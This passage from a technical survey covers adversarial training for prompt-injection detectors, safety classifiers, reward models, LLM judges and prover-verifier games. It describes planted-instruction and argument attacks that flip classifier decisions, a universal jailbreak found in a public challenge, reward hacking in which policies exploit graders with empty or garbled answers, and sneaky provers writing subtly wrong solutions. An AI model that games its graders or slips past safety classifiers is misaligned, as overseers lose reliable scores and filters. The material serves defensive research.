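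Training on shifted vectors took less compute and was more effective here than training on attacked texts, although He and colleagues note that more rounds might improve the latter. The attacks in the test only added tokens to a review, so the results do not show how accurately these classifiers would label a review that someone wrote from scratch to mislead them.

### Paraphrases or shifted vectors

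Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, compared the two kinds of training against an attacker who rewrites whole sentences. Their classifier protects AI agents that read web pages, emails and other documents, where an outsider may have planted instructions. It checks each sentence in the light of the user's request and the surrounding text, and removes those it considers malicious. Training minimises

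$$\alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the adversarial examples.

For one version, Liu and colleagues shifted the vector that represents a malicious sentence, using the one-step attack that Wong and colleagues used for images. The shifted vector might not match any real sentence. For the other version, a language model paraphrased each malicious instruction in seven styles before training began. The test used a stronger attack, in which another language model rewrote each instruction over six attempts and received the result after each one.

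The table gives results for two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn. "Tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it, and "attacks" is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Training of the detector | $\alpha$ | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDyn, tasks | AgentDyn, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
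| Ordinary | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Shifted vectors | 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifted vectors | 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The two versions offer nearly the same trade-off, though paraphrases often do slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods developed for images can protect against real changes of wording. Paraphrases made in advance helped, although training on synonym attacks made in advance had done little for earlier text classifiers. This may be because rewriting a whole instruction in several styles covers more of what an attacker would try.

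Most of the protection, however, came from the detector itself rather than from adversarial training. On AgentDyn, setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 prevented only about two more attacks in every hundred, and the agent completed 11 or 12 percentage points fewer tasks. At 0.05, the detector removed so much harmless text that the agent could hardly work. Adversarial training interfered little with banking tasks but a great deal with software tasks, so a developer would have to choose $\alpha$ separately for each use.

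### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from obtaining dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons, from its Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each kind, and other steps translate, rephrase and disguise them in ways that attackers are known to use. One classifier trained on this material checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. If a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples, which takes much less time than having people write them.

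Outside testers attacked an early version for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of real user traffic than Claude did without classifiers, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

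Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration with eight levels. Within a week, four participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier 3,000 hours of testing had therefore not shown that no universal jailbreak existed. The two tests also used different versions of the system.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to one that needs more. This took about 40 times less computation than running a large classifier on every conversation, and the system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours.

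### Arguments that change the answer

A text can also mislead a classifier by arguing for the wrong answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *JevAdvBench* (2026) on language models that return a decision, such as a probability, a choice from a list or a score, instead of text. Their main target was Jev, a commercial model that other services use to approve or block requests automatically. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, and used language models to discard changes that altered the right answer.

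Synonyms, paraphrases and reordered options each turned at most 9.1% of the model Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. A plausible but invalid argument for a wrong answer did so for 77.2% of them, and a planted command to give that answer did so for 92.0%. When the same request was simply repeated, 0.17% became wrong. Across all twelve kinds of attack, 46.3% of correct decisions became wrong, and the same altered texts misled eight other models 34% to 52% of the time.

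These rates depend on the reference answers, which for 586 of the 862 questions were Jev's own answers from repeated runs. Hu and colleagues checked most of those answers with three language models, which almost always agreed, but models can make the same mistake. Still, errors in a few percent of the reference answers could not explain the gap between 9% and 77%.

Even when a service acted only on decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8, 23.5% of the decisions it acted on under attack were wrong. In one deployed system, Jev blocked a harmful request but let the same request through when it included an added argument.

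A filter that looks for planted commands would probably miss a misleading argument that contains none. The problem is harder for a model that checks solutions, because every incorrect solution it reads is itself an argument for a wrong answer.

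## Hardening the models that grade other models' answers

Developers often train a language model on scores that another model gives to its answers. If the scoring model rates some kind of bad answer too highly, the language model can learn to produce more answers of that kind.

### How training against a score becomes an attack

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score, $R(x, y)$. It usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred, $y_w$, and one that they rejected, $y_l$. Training minimises the average over the pairs of

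$$-\log \sigma\left(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the preferred answer is better. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Because only the difference matters, a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

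Reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model, called the policy, to maximise the average of

$$R(x, y) - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the same model before this training. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. It plays a role similar to epsilon, but it is a cost and not a fixed limit.

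Apart from that penalty, this is an attacker's objective, even if nobody intends an attack, because it rewards finding inputs that the model scores highly whether or not they deserve it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality of the answers stays the same or falls. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests for it by tracking both the score and the true accuracy of a policy during ordinary training on maths problems. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a key trigger is that the policy changes during training and starts to write answers unlike those the reward model scores reliably.

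### Four kinds of attack on scoring models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models together with two kinds of model used in search engines, retrievers and rerankers. A retriever turns a query and each passage into vectors and compares them. A reranker reads the query and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. All three kinds of model fail by giving a worse text a higher score than a better one.

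The attacks fall into four groups:

- **Simple edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **Gradient-guided swaps** replace tokens (words or pieces of words) by the HotFlip method.
- **Language-model swaps** replace words with ones that a language model considers likely in the context.
- **Insertions** add an unrelated sentence or, for search models, the query itself.

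For the first three attacks, a search tried 256 edited versions at each step, for up to 512 steps. The tests on reward models used three rejected answers to each of 100 prompts, and an attack succeeded if the edited answer outscored the preferred one. For sentence insertion, the attacker instead added the sentence to the preferred answer and succeeded if that answer's score rose at all.

To train against simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues made an edited version $y'$ of each answer and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

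$$w \max\left(0,\; R(x, y') - R(x, y)\right)^2.$$

The penalty is $0.25w$ if an edit raises the score from 1.0 to 1.5, and zero if the score stays the same or falls. Two other methods tested were one-step PGD on the word vectors and a penalty on any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. Combined training used PGD on every answer, along with one of the three kinds of edit, chosen at random.

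The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The last column gives the average number of language-model swaps an attack needed.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences | Language-model swaps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 48.6 |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 71.4 |
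| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 76.2 |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 65.8 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 73.5 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 61.3 |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 83.1 |

Combined training reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps by about 31 percentage points, but that of language-model swaps by only 2.3. The average number of swaps in language-model attacks rose from 48.6 to 83.1, partly because each failed attack counts as 512 steps. Among successful attacks alone, the average rose from about 45 to about 70.

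These high success rates partly reflect the long search. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever with simple edits and a smaller search, training against such edits appeared to cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. With the full search, the rate fell only from nearly 100% to 78%.

The figures for language-model swaps may also be too high, because nobody checked that the edited answer was still the worse one. In one published example, the answer was a guide to making a tool that generates racial slurs. After 195 swaps it outscored a refusal, but the swaps had added a warning that such content was illegal. The answer was still bad, though the warning may have justified some of the increase in its score. The same problem affected the synonym attacks on earlier text classifiers.

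### Why protection does not carry over

Each penalty applies only to the kind of edited text used in training. Gradient-guided swaps tend to produce nonsense, so a model could learn to resist them by marking down garbled text, which would help little against fluent substitutes. PGD shifts every word vector slightly, while an inserted sentence adds many new words and leaves the original ones in place. These differences are a likely reason for the poor transfer, though the experiments do not isolate the cause.

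Training against one attack can make another easier. A reranker trained against insertions was almost immune to them, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%, and the swaps needed 52 steps instead of 62. By contrast, training reward models on inserted sentences gave them some protection against all three kinds of edit, and more than PGD did.

Better ordinary training may help as much as adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked a reward model of the same size that other developers trained on 26 million pairs, apparently without adversarial training. Language-model swaps succeeded against it 89.7% of the time and needed 180 steps on average, so it was harder to attack this way than the model with combined training. A version with 8 billion parameters was easier to attack, so size alone did not explain the result.

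### Training a policy with the hardened scorer

Tamber and colleagues then used reward models with 8 billion parameters to train policies of the same size. Policies trained with a hardened reward model drifted less from their starting point. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two penalties on drift, the policy trained with the moderately hardened reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model won 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

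These gains are statistically significant but small. The moderately hardened scorer was also slightly more accurate on standard tests (67.8% against 66.9%), which could explain part of them. A more strongly hardened version was hardly more accurate than the ordinary scorer, at 67.1%, but its policies did about as well as the moderately hardened scorer's, which suggests that robustness itself helped. The evidence is weaker because it relies on a language-model judge, which can also be misled.

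### Searching for bad answers that score well

Editing existing answers covers only some of what a policy might write. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate policy to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, needs no human labels for these answers because it treats an answer as probably bad if the first reward model scores it highly and a second scores it very low.

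With $R_1$ for the model under attack and $R_2$ for the second model, the attacking policy receives the reward

$$R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt. Answers below this threshold always earn less than answers above it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and $\lambda$ is 10. An answer that both models score at 1 earns $1 - 10 = -9$, while one that they score at 1 and −2 earns $1 + 20 = 21$. The large $\lambda$ matters because two models can also disagree about how good a good answer is. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two scores equal weight, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

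Disagreement between the two reward models is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. In a test that used a third reward model in place of human judgment, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from the attacking policy. Adv-RM therefore keeps only answers on which the two models disagree far more than usual.

The attack worked on three of the best reward models of the time. Human judges who did not know which method had produced each answer confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks on the three models, compared with 13% to 20% for TextFooler. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, and another gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

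To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad answer with an ordinary one of above-average score, labelled the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the hardened model improved for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in as those trained against an ordinary one, but their best quality was only slightly higher.

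The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the bad answers were too similar. The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly. Its own attack failed after two rounds, but that is little evidence that other attacks would fail.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, add a separate detector called an "auditor". One policy searches for weaknesses in a fixed reward model, while the auditor learns to use the reward model's internal values to recognise answers that exploit those weaknesses. An auditor trained in one domain also helped to suppress reward hacking in others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that updating the grader along with the policy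 is not always enough, because the two may settle into reward hacking that is harder to see.

### Judges that accept a blank page

Many developers use a general language model as a judge, which is given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs "yes" if the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in this method when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted.

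They then tried ten such responses, including a single space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often judges accepted these responses.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
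| The same, with empty openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labeled these sentences "no", and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judge agreed with people about as well as before. But most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary examples.

In the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good judgment with fairly few false acceptances, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion, so larger judges were not safer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the false acceptances to a tendency, stronger in larger models, to solve the question instead of assessing the response. One result from Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, the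 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate on grade-school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

Policies have learned to exploit the same flaw in other judges during training. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a small policy on maths problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In five of ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Across these runs and ten more on easier problems, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. After Li and colleagues trained the judge to reject a collection of misleading strings, none of the runs collapsed, and the average number of wrong answers accepted on the harder problems fell from 655 to 42.

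The same recipe only partly protected another judge, Omni-Judge. Strings found on related models could mislead it on 99% of problems before hardening and on none afterwards, but strings found on other families of models misled it on 30% before and 32% afterwards. Most of the training strings were of two types. When Li and colleagues gave nine types equal weight in training, the rate for other families fell to 10%, so the variety of the attacks in training mattered more than their number.

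### Grading one step at a time

A process reward model grades each step of a solution, so it can reject faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains such a grader against a generator that rewrites correct steps. The generator earns 1 point for an incorrect step that the grader accepts, earns nothing for an incorrect step that the grader rejects, and loses 1 point if the step is still correct. The grader earns 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one.

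A program labels each rewritten step by comparing its wording, names, numbers, and order of operations with those of the reference solution. No person has to label the steps, but the program could presumably mislabel a valid but unusual rewrite. Half of the grader's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the grader can still detect old errors.

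Juneja and colleagues used the grader to guide four language models on five sets of maths and science problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, although a plain average of the scores they list gives 2.3. The gain came entirely from problems less like those in the training data. A model trained with the grader as its source of reward solved 86.8% of a standard set of maths problems, compared with 83.0% for the earlier grader and 80.0% when only the final answer counted.

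The grader still accepted some solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, including one that applied a test for alternating series to a series that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator seldom managed to produce such errors, so the grader had little chance to learn to detect them. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore does not treat adversarial training alone as evidence of robustness, and tests finished graders on a varied archive of failures.

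## Prover-verifier training as adversarial training

Developers harden a reward model by searching for bad answers that it scores highly and adding them to its training data. Prover-verifier training repeats this search in every round, and also trains a helpful prover to write correct answers that the verifier can recognise as correct. Its objective closely resembles that of adversarial training for images.

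### The two objectives side by side

Let $v$ be the verifier, $h$ the helpful prover and $s$ a sneaky prover that writes incorrect solutions. If the sneaky prover does its job perfectly, the verifier's objective is

$$\min_v \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}(v, x, h(x))\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{s \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}(v, x, s(x))\right],$$

where $x$ is a problem and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of provers that the developer considers. The sneaky prover carries out the inner maximization and the verifier the outer minimization.

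| | Image classifier | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | A small change to each pixel | A whole incorrect solution |
| What limits the attacker | Epsilon | The prover's model class and training budget |
| How the attacker searches | Gradient steps through the classifier | Reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores |
| When a new attack begins | At every training step | Once per round, for thousands of steps |
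| What fixes the right label | The label of the original image | A known answer to the problem |

In the image objective, the attacker searches separately around every image, whereas a sneaky prover has to attack all problems with a single set of parameters. This would make no difference if $\mathcal{H}$ contained every possible function from problems to solutions, because the best prover would then give the most misleading solution to each problem. A real model can't represent every such function, so a verifier that withstands every prover in $\mathcal{H}$ might still accept a bad solution found by searching on one problem alone.

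The helpful prover has no counterpart in image classification, where the photographs are fixed. During training, the helpful prover learns which solutions the verifier accepts. The verifier can therefore reject any solution it cannot check, as long as the helpful prover learns to avoid such solutions. This eases the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but the helpful prover may solve fewer problems.

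Synonym attacks on text classifiers often changed the correct label of the text. Prover-verifier training with known answers avoids this problem because a program checks each solution's final answer against the known one, so the attacker cannot gain by changing what counts as correct. However, a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning also counts as correct, so training does not directly teach the verifier to reject it.

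A prover samples its text one token at a time, so gradients can't pass from the verifier's score back to the prover's parameters. The prover learns only from the scores, which makes it a black-box attacker. Gradient masking in the verifier therefore doesn't affect it, but reinforcement learning can also get stuck, so a failed run, like a failed PGD attack, doesn't prove that the verifier is robust.

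### Why the verifier should choose first

Anil and colleagues study yes-or-no questions. The prover sees an input $x$ and sends a message $z$, and the verifier gives a probability $p_v$ to each answer. The prover always argues for "yes" (written as 1), whatever the right answer $y$ is. The two losses are

$$L_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(1 \mid x, z)\right].$$

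The same prover thus helps the verifier when the right answer is "yes" and attacks it when the right answer is "no".

Anil and colleagues asked which of eight versions of the game have the desired equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would benefit from changing. The versions differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the input becomes known. A player who chooses first takes the other's response into account.

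| Order of choices | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, then prover, with the input revealed after the verifier's choice (two versions) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then the input | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the input | No | No | The prover sends nothing useful |
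| Input revealed before the verifier's choice (four versions) | No | No | The verifier simply outputs the right answer |

The case in which the prover chooses first is the least obvious. Suppose half of the inputs have the answer "yes". If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If the prover's messages are informative enough for the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on one half of the inputs and 0.1 on the other, the prover's loss rises to

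$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\log 0.9 - \log 0.1) \approx 1.20.$$

The prover does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

If the verifier chooses its strategy first and is sound, the prover can lower its loss only by proving correct answers. The min-max objective of adversarial training has the same order, since the attacker responds to a classifier whose parameters are already fixed.

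Calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes too much computation for large networks. Anil and colleagues therefore alternated ordinary gradient steps for the two players, which searches for an equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once. That game also has bad equilibria, so they had to test the result separately. The verifier's accuracy during training was not enough evidence, because the verifier might have learned to recognise an accidental cue in the prover's messages instead of checking the proof.

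In their test, they froze the verifier and strengthened the attack in two ways. They trained the prover further, and also used a powerful optimiser to adjust the messages directly to make the verifier output "yes". In the first of two tasks, the input was a single bit, and the prover could send a token that proved the bit's value or one of 14 that proved nothing. In the second, the prover pointed to a place in a 10-by-10 image where the verifier should look for a plus sign of a certain colour.

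The verifier trained in the game accepted every correct claim in both tasks. Its specificity, the share of false claims it rejected, was 1.0 in every test except one, where directly optimised messages lowered it to 0.99. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped had a specificity of 0.0 throughout, meaning it accepted every false claim. Anil and colleagues mostly call this score precision, but their table captions also call it specificity, and only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every correct claim.

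This is a good test by the standards of robustness research, because both attacks adapted to the finished verifier and training had not used the direct search over messages. But the tasks are tiny, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may be hard-to-find incorrect proofs that the verifier would accept.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

A prover and a verifier that only cooperate can agree on a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pictures of boats and islands, all of which include sea and sky. The prover shows the verifier one part of each picture. If it shows sea for every boat and sky for every island, a verifier that knows the code is always right, even though neither sea nor sky distinguishes boats from islands.

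Their remedy is an adversary. A helpful prover called Merlin and an adversarial one called Morgana each select a few pixels. The verifier, Arthur, sees one selection without knowing who made it, and may answer "Don't know". Morgana can defeat the code by showing the sky in a picture of a boat. With $A_y$ for the probability that Arthur gives to the right label and $A_0$ for that of "Don't know", Arthur minimises the average of

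$$-(1-\gamma)\log A_y(\text{Merlin's pixels}) \;-\; \gamma \log\left(A_0 + A_y\right)(\text{Morgana's pixels}).$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much soundness counts. The perturbation set here consists of every way of hiding all but a few pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness to adversarial robustness.

An experiment on census data shows why soundness matters. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to reveal one fact about each person, and penalised him for revealing the person's sex. With $\gamma$ at zero, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which fact he was shown. With $\gamma$ at 0.67, Merlin revealed the person's sex despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

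They also prove a lower bound on how informative Merlin's selections are. Take Merlin's selection from a random picture, then pick another random picture that contains the same pixels. The precision is the probability that both have the same label. For two equally common labels, if Arthur fails on at most a share $\epsilon_c$ of Merlin's selections and Morgana misleads him on at most a share $\epsilon_s$ of pictures,

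$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on pictures where she could use one of his selections. The number $\kappa$ measures how strongly the same features are concentrated in a few pictures of one class but spread over many of the other. When $\kappa$ is large, Merlin can use an uninformative code that Morgana can rarely exploit.

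Suppose both error rates are 5% and $\kappa$ is 1. If Morgana is as capable as Merlin, $\alpha$ is 1 and the precision is at least 90%. If she succeeds only a tenth as often as he does, the same measured error rates guarantee a precision of only 61%. Nobody can yet measure $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset, and $\alpha$ also has to be assumed. Wäldchen and colleagues assumed modest values for both in tests on pairs of MNIST digits. The bound always stayed below the measured precision, but it was loose when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

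The method works poorly on larger and more varied images if the provers select pixels. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) let the provers select from a list of concepts instead. For photographs, a fixed CLIP model scores how well each image matches each concept, and the verifier receives the scores for only 32 concepts. Completeness in the table is the share of images that the verifier labels correctly with Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share for which Morgana fails to make the verifier give a wrong label.

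| Dataset | Provers select | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Pixels | 15.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Concepts | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixels | 35.1% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | Concepts | 67.0% | 99.9% |

The pixel versions show that soundness means little by itself, since a verifier that always answers "Don't know" is perfectly sound. The concept versions are much more useful, but their soundness was measured against the Morgana that trained alongside the verifier. That Morgana adapted to the verifier during training, but a new one given more time might fool it more often. Morgana also cannot alter the picture, so the threat model does not cover an attacker who makes small changes to the pixels, which could change the concept scores themselves.

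### What one message cannot prove

In the basic protocol of Anil and colleagues, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Their proof that equilibria match complete and sound protocols assumes that an error-free protocol exists. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that if the verifier never accepts a false claim, this protocol can only handle problems in NP, those whose "yes" answers have short proofs. It also shows that if the verifier may make some errors, being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for the protocol to be valid, meaning that its worst-case completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1.

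A valid protocol may fail to be an equilibrium because the prover can still gain by changing its message. In one example, the verifier wrongly accepts a certain input with probability 3/8 if the prover sends one message and 5/8 if it sends another. The prover will switch to the second message, although the protocol is valid with either.

An equilibrium may be invalid because the players minimise average losses, whereas validity depends on the worst input. Suppose 97% of the programs a verifier receives are correct, and it cannot distinguish them from the incorrect ones. It then keeps its average loss low by accepting almost every program, including nearly all the incorrect ones. Ordinary training of an image classifier has the same weakness.

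Hammond and Adam-Day therefore propose a protocol with several rounds of questions and answers, where the losses depend on the worst input. They prove that its approximate equilibria, when the verifier chooses first, are exactly the valid protocols. In principle, a verifier that can ask random questions of a prover with unlimited computing power can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. These results assume idealised players, and training may not find the equilibrium.

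In their first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points had the same structure. A verifier that can ask questions can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly, but the other protocols brought no improvement. A verifier that only receives a message cannot use this method, and Hammond and Adam-Day explain that learning it is harder with two provers.

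The second experiment is closer to practical use. Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o-mini to insert subtle bugs into correct Python programs, changing a median of seven characters, and kept only the altered programs that failed at least one test. They then trained GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for eight training rounds. The protocols with several rounds of questions improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain probably came from a flaw in the training recipe that made the verifier trained alone reject too many programs. Correcting the flaw raised that verifier's accuracy considerably.

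To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each trained system ten times on every program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did better on this measure than a verifier working alone. But repeating the same conversation is a weak attack, because it uses the prover from training and does not search for an argument that would mislead the trained verifier.

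### Training provers and verifiers on maths problems

Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to grade-school maths problems, using language models from the GPT-4 family. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to an existing collection and split the training problems evenly between the prover and the verifier. They used one model for both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and set its role in the prompt. For the sneaky role, they asked it for a detailed solution with a subtle flaw that changed the answer.

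Each round has three steps:

1. Train a new verifier, starting from the same initial parameters each time. Its examples are solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. Train a new prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, again from its initial parameters.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the examples for the next verifier.

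Prover-verifier training carries only the training examples over from one round to the next. This makes it more like the loops in which people write misleading texts than like PGD training, which improves the same classifier step by step.

The verifier gives each solution a score $V(x, z)$ and learns from pairs of a correct solution $z_c$ and an incorrect one $z_w$ to the same problem. Its loss is the average of

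$$-\log \sigma\left(V(x, z_c) - V(x, z_w)\right) + \lambda V(x, z)^2.$$

The first term is the usual reward-model loss, and the second keeps the scores near zero.

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. All three use the verifier's score, and two also depend on whether the solution fits the prover's role. The helpful prover's role is to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover's is to write incorrect ones.

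- The **relative reward** first subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. Any solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its relative score if it fits the role, and minus that score if it does not.
- The **gated reward** is the verifier's score if the solution fits the role, and −2 otherwise.
- The **score-only reward** is the verifier's score, whatever the role.

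Suppose a batch contains four solutions with an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | Score | Relative reward, helpful | Relative reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The relative reward prioritizes being convincing over being correct, because it penalizes the helpful prover more for an unconvincing correct solution than for a mildly convincing incorrect one. This reward does not meet the conditions under which Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game has the right equilibria, but it worked best in practice.

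With this reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps in later rounds to write incorrect solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. By itself, this is weak evidence that the verifier became more robust, because the two provers shared their parameters and training one could have hindered the other.

### Fresh attacks on the finished verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues therefore used each of the three rewards to train new provers that were always sneaky against the finished verifiers. Under the first two rewards, an attack succeeded if 95% of the prover's solutions were incorrect and those incorrect solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Under the score-only reward, an attack succeeded if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

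The results depended on the size of the verifier, which Kirchner and colleagues measured by the computation used in its initial training. No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers 1/100 the size of the prover, except in round 0, when the verifier had not yet been trained on adversarial examples. Two of the three attacks succeeded against verifiers 1/1,000 the size of the prover until round 4, though the attacks took longer in later rounds.

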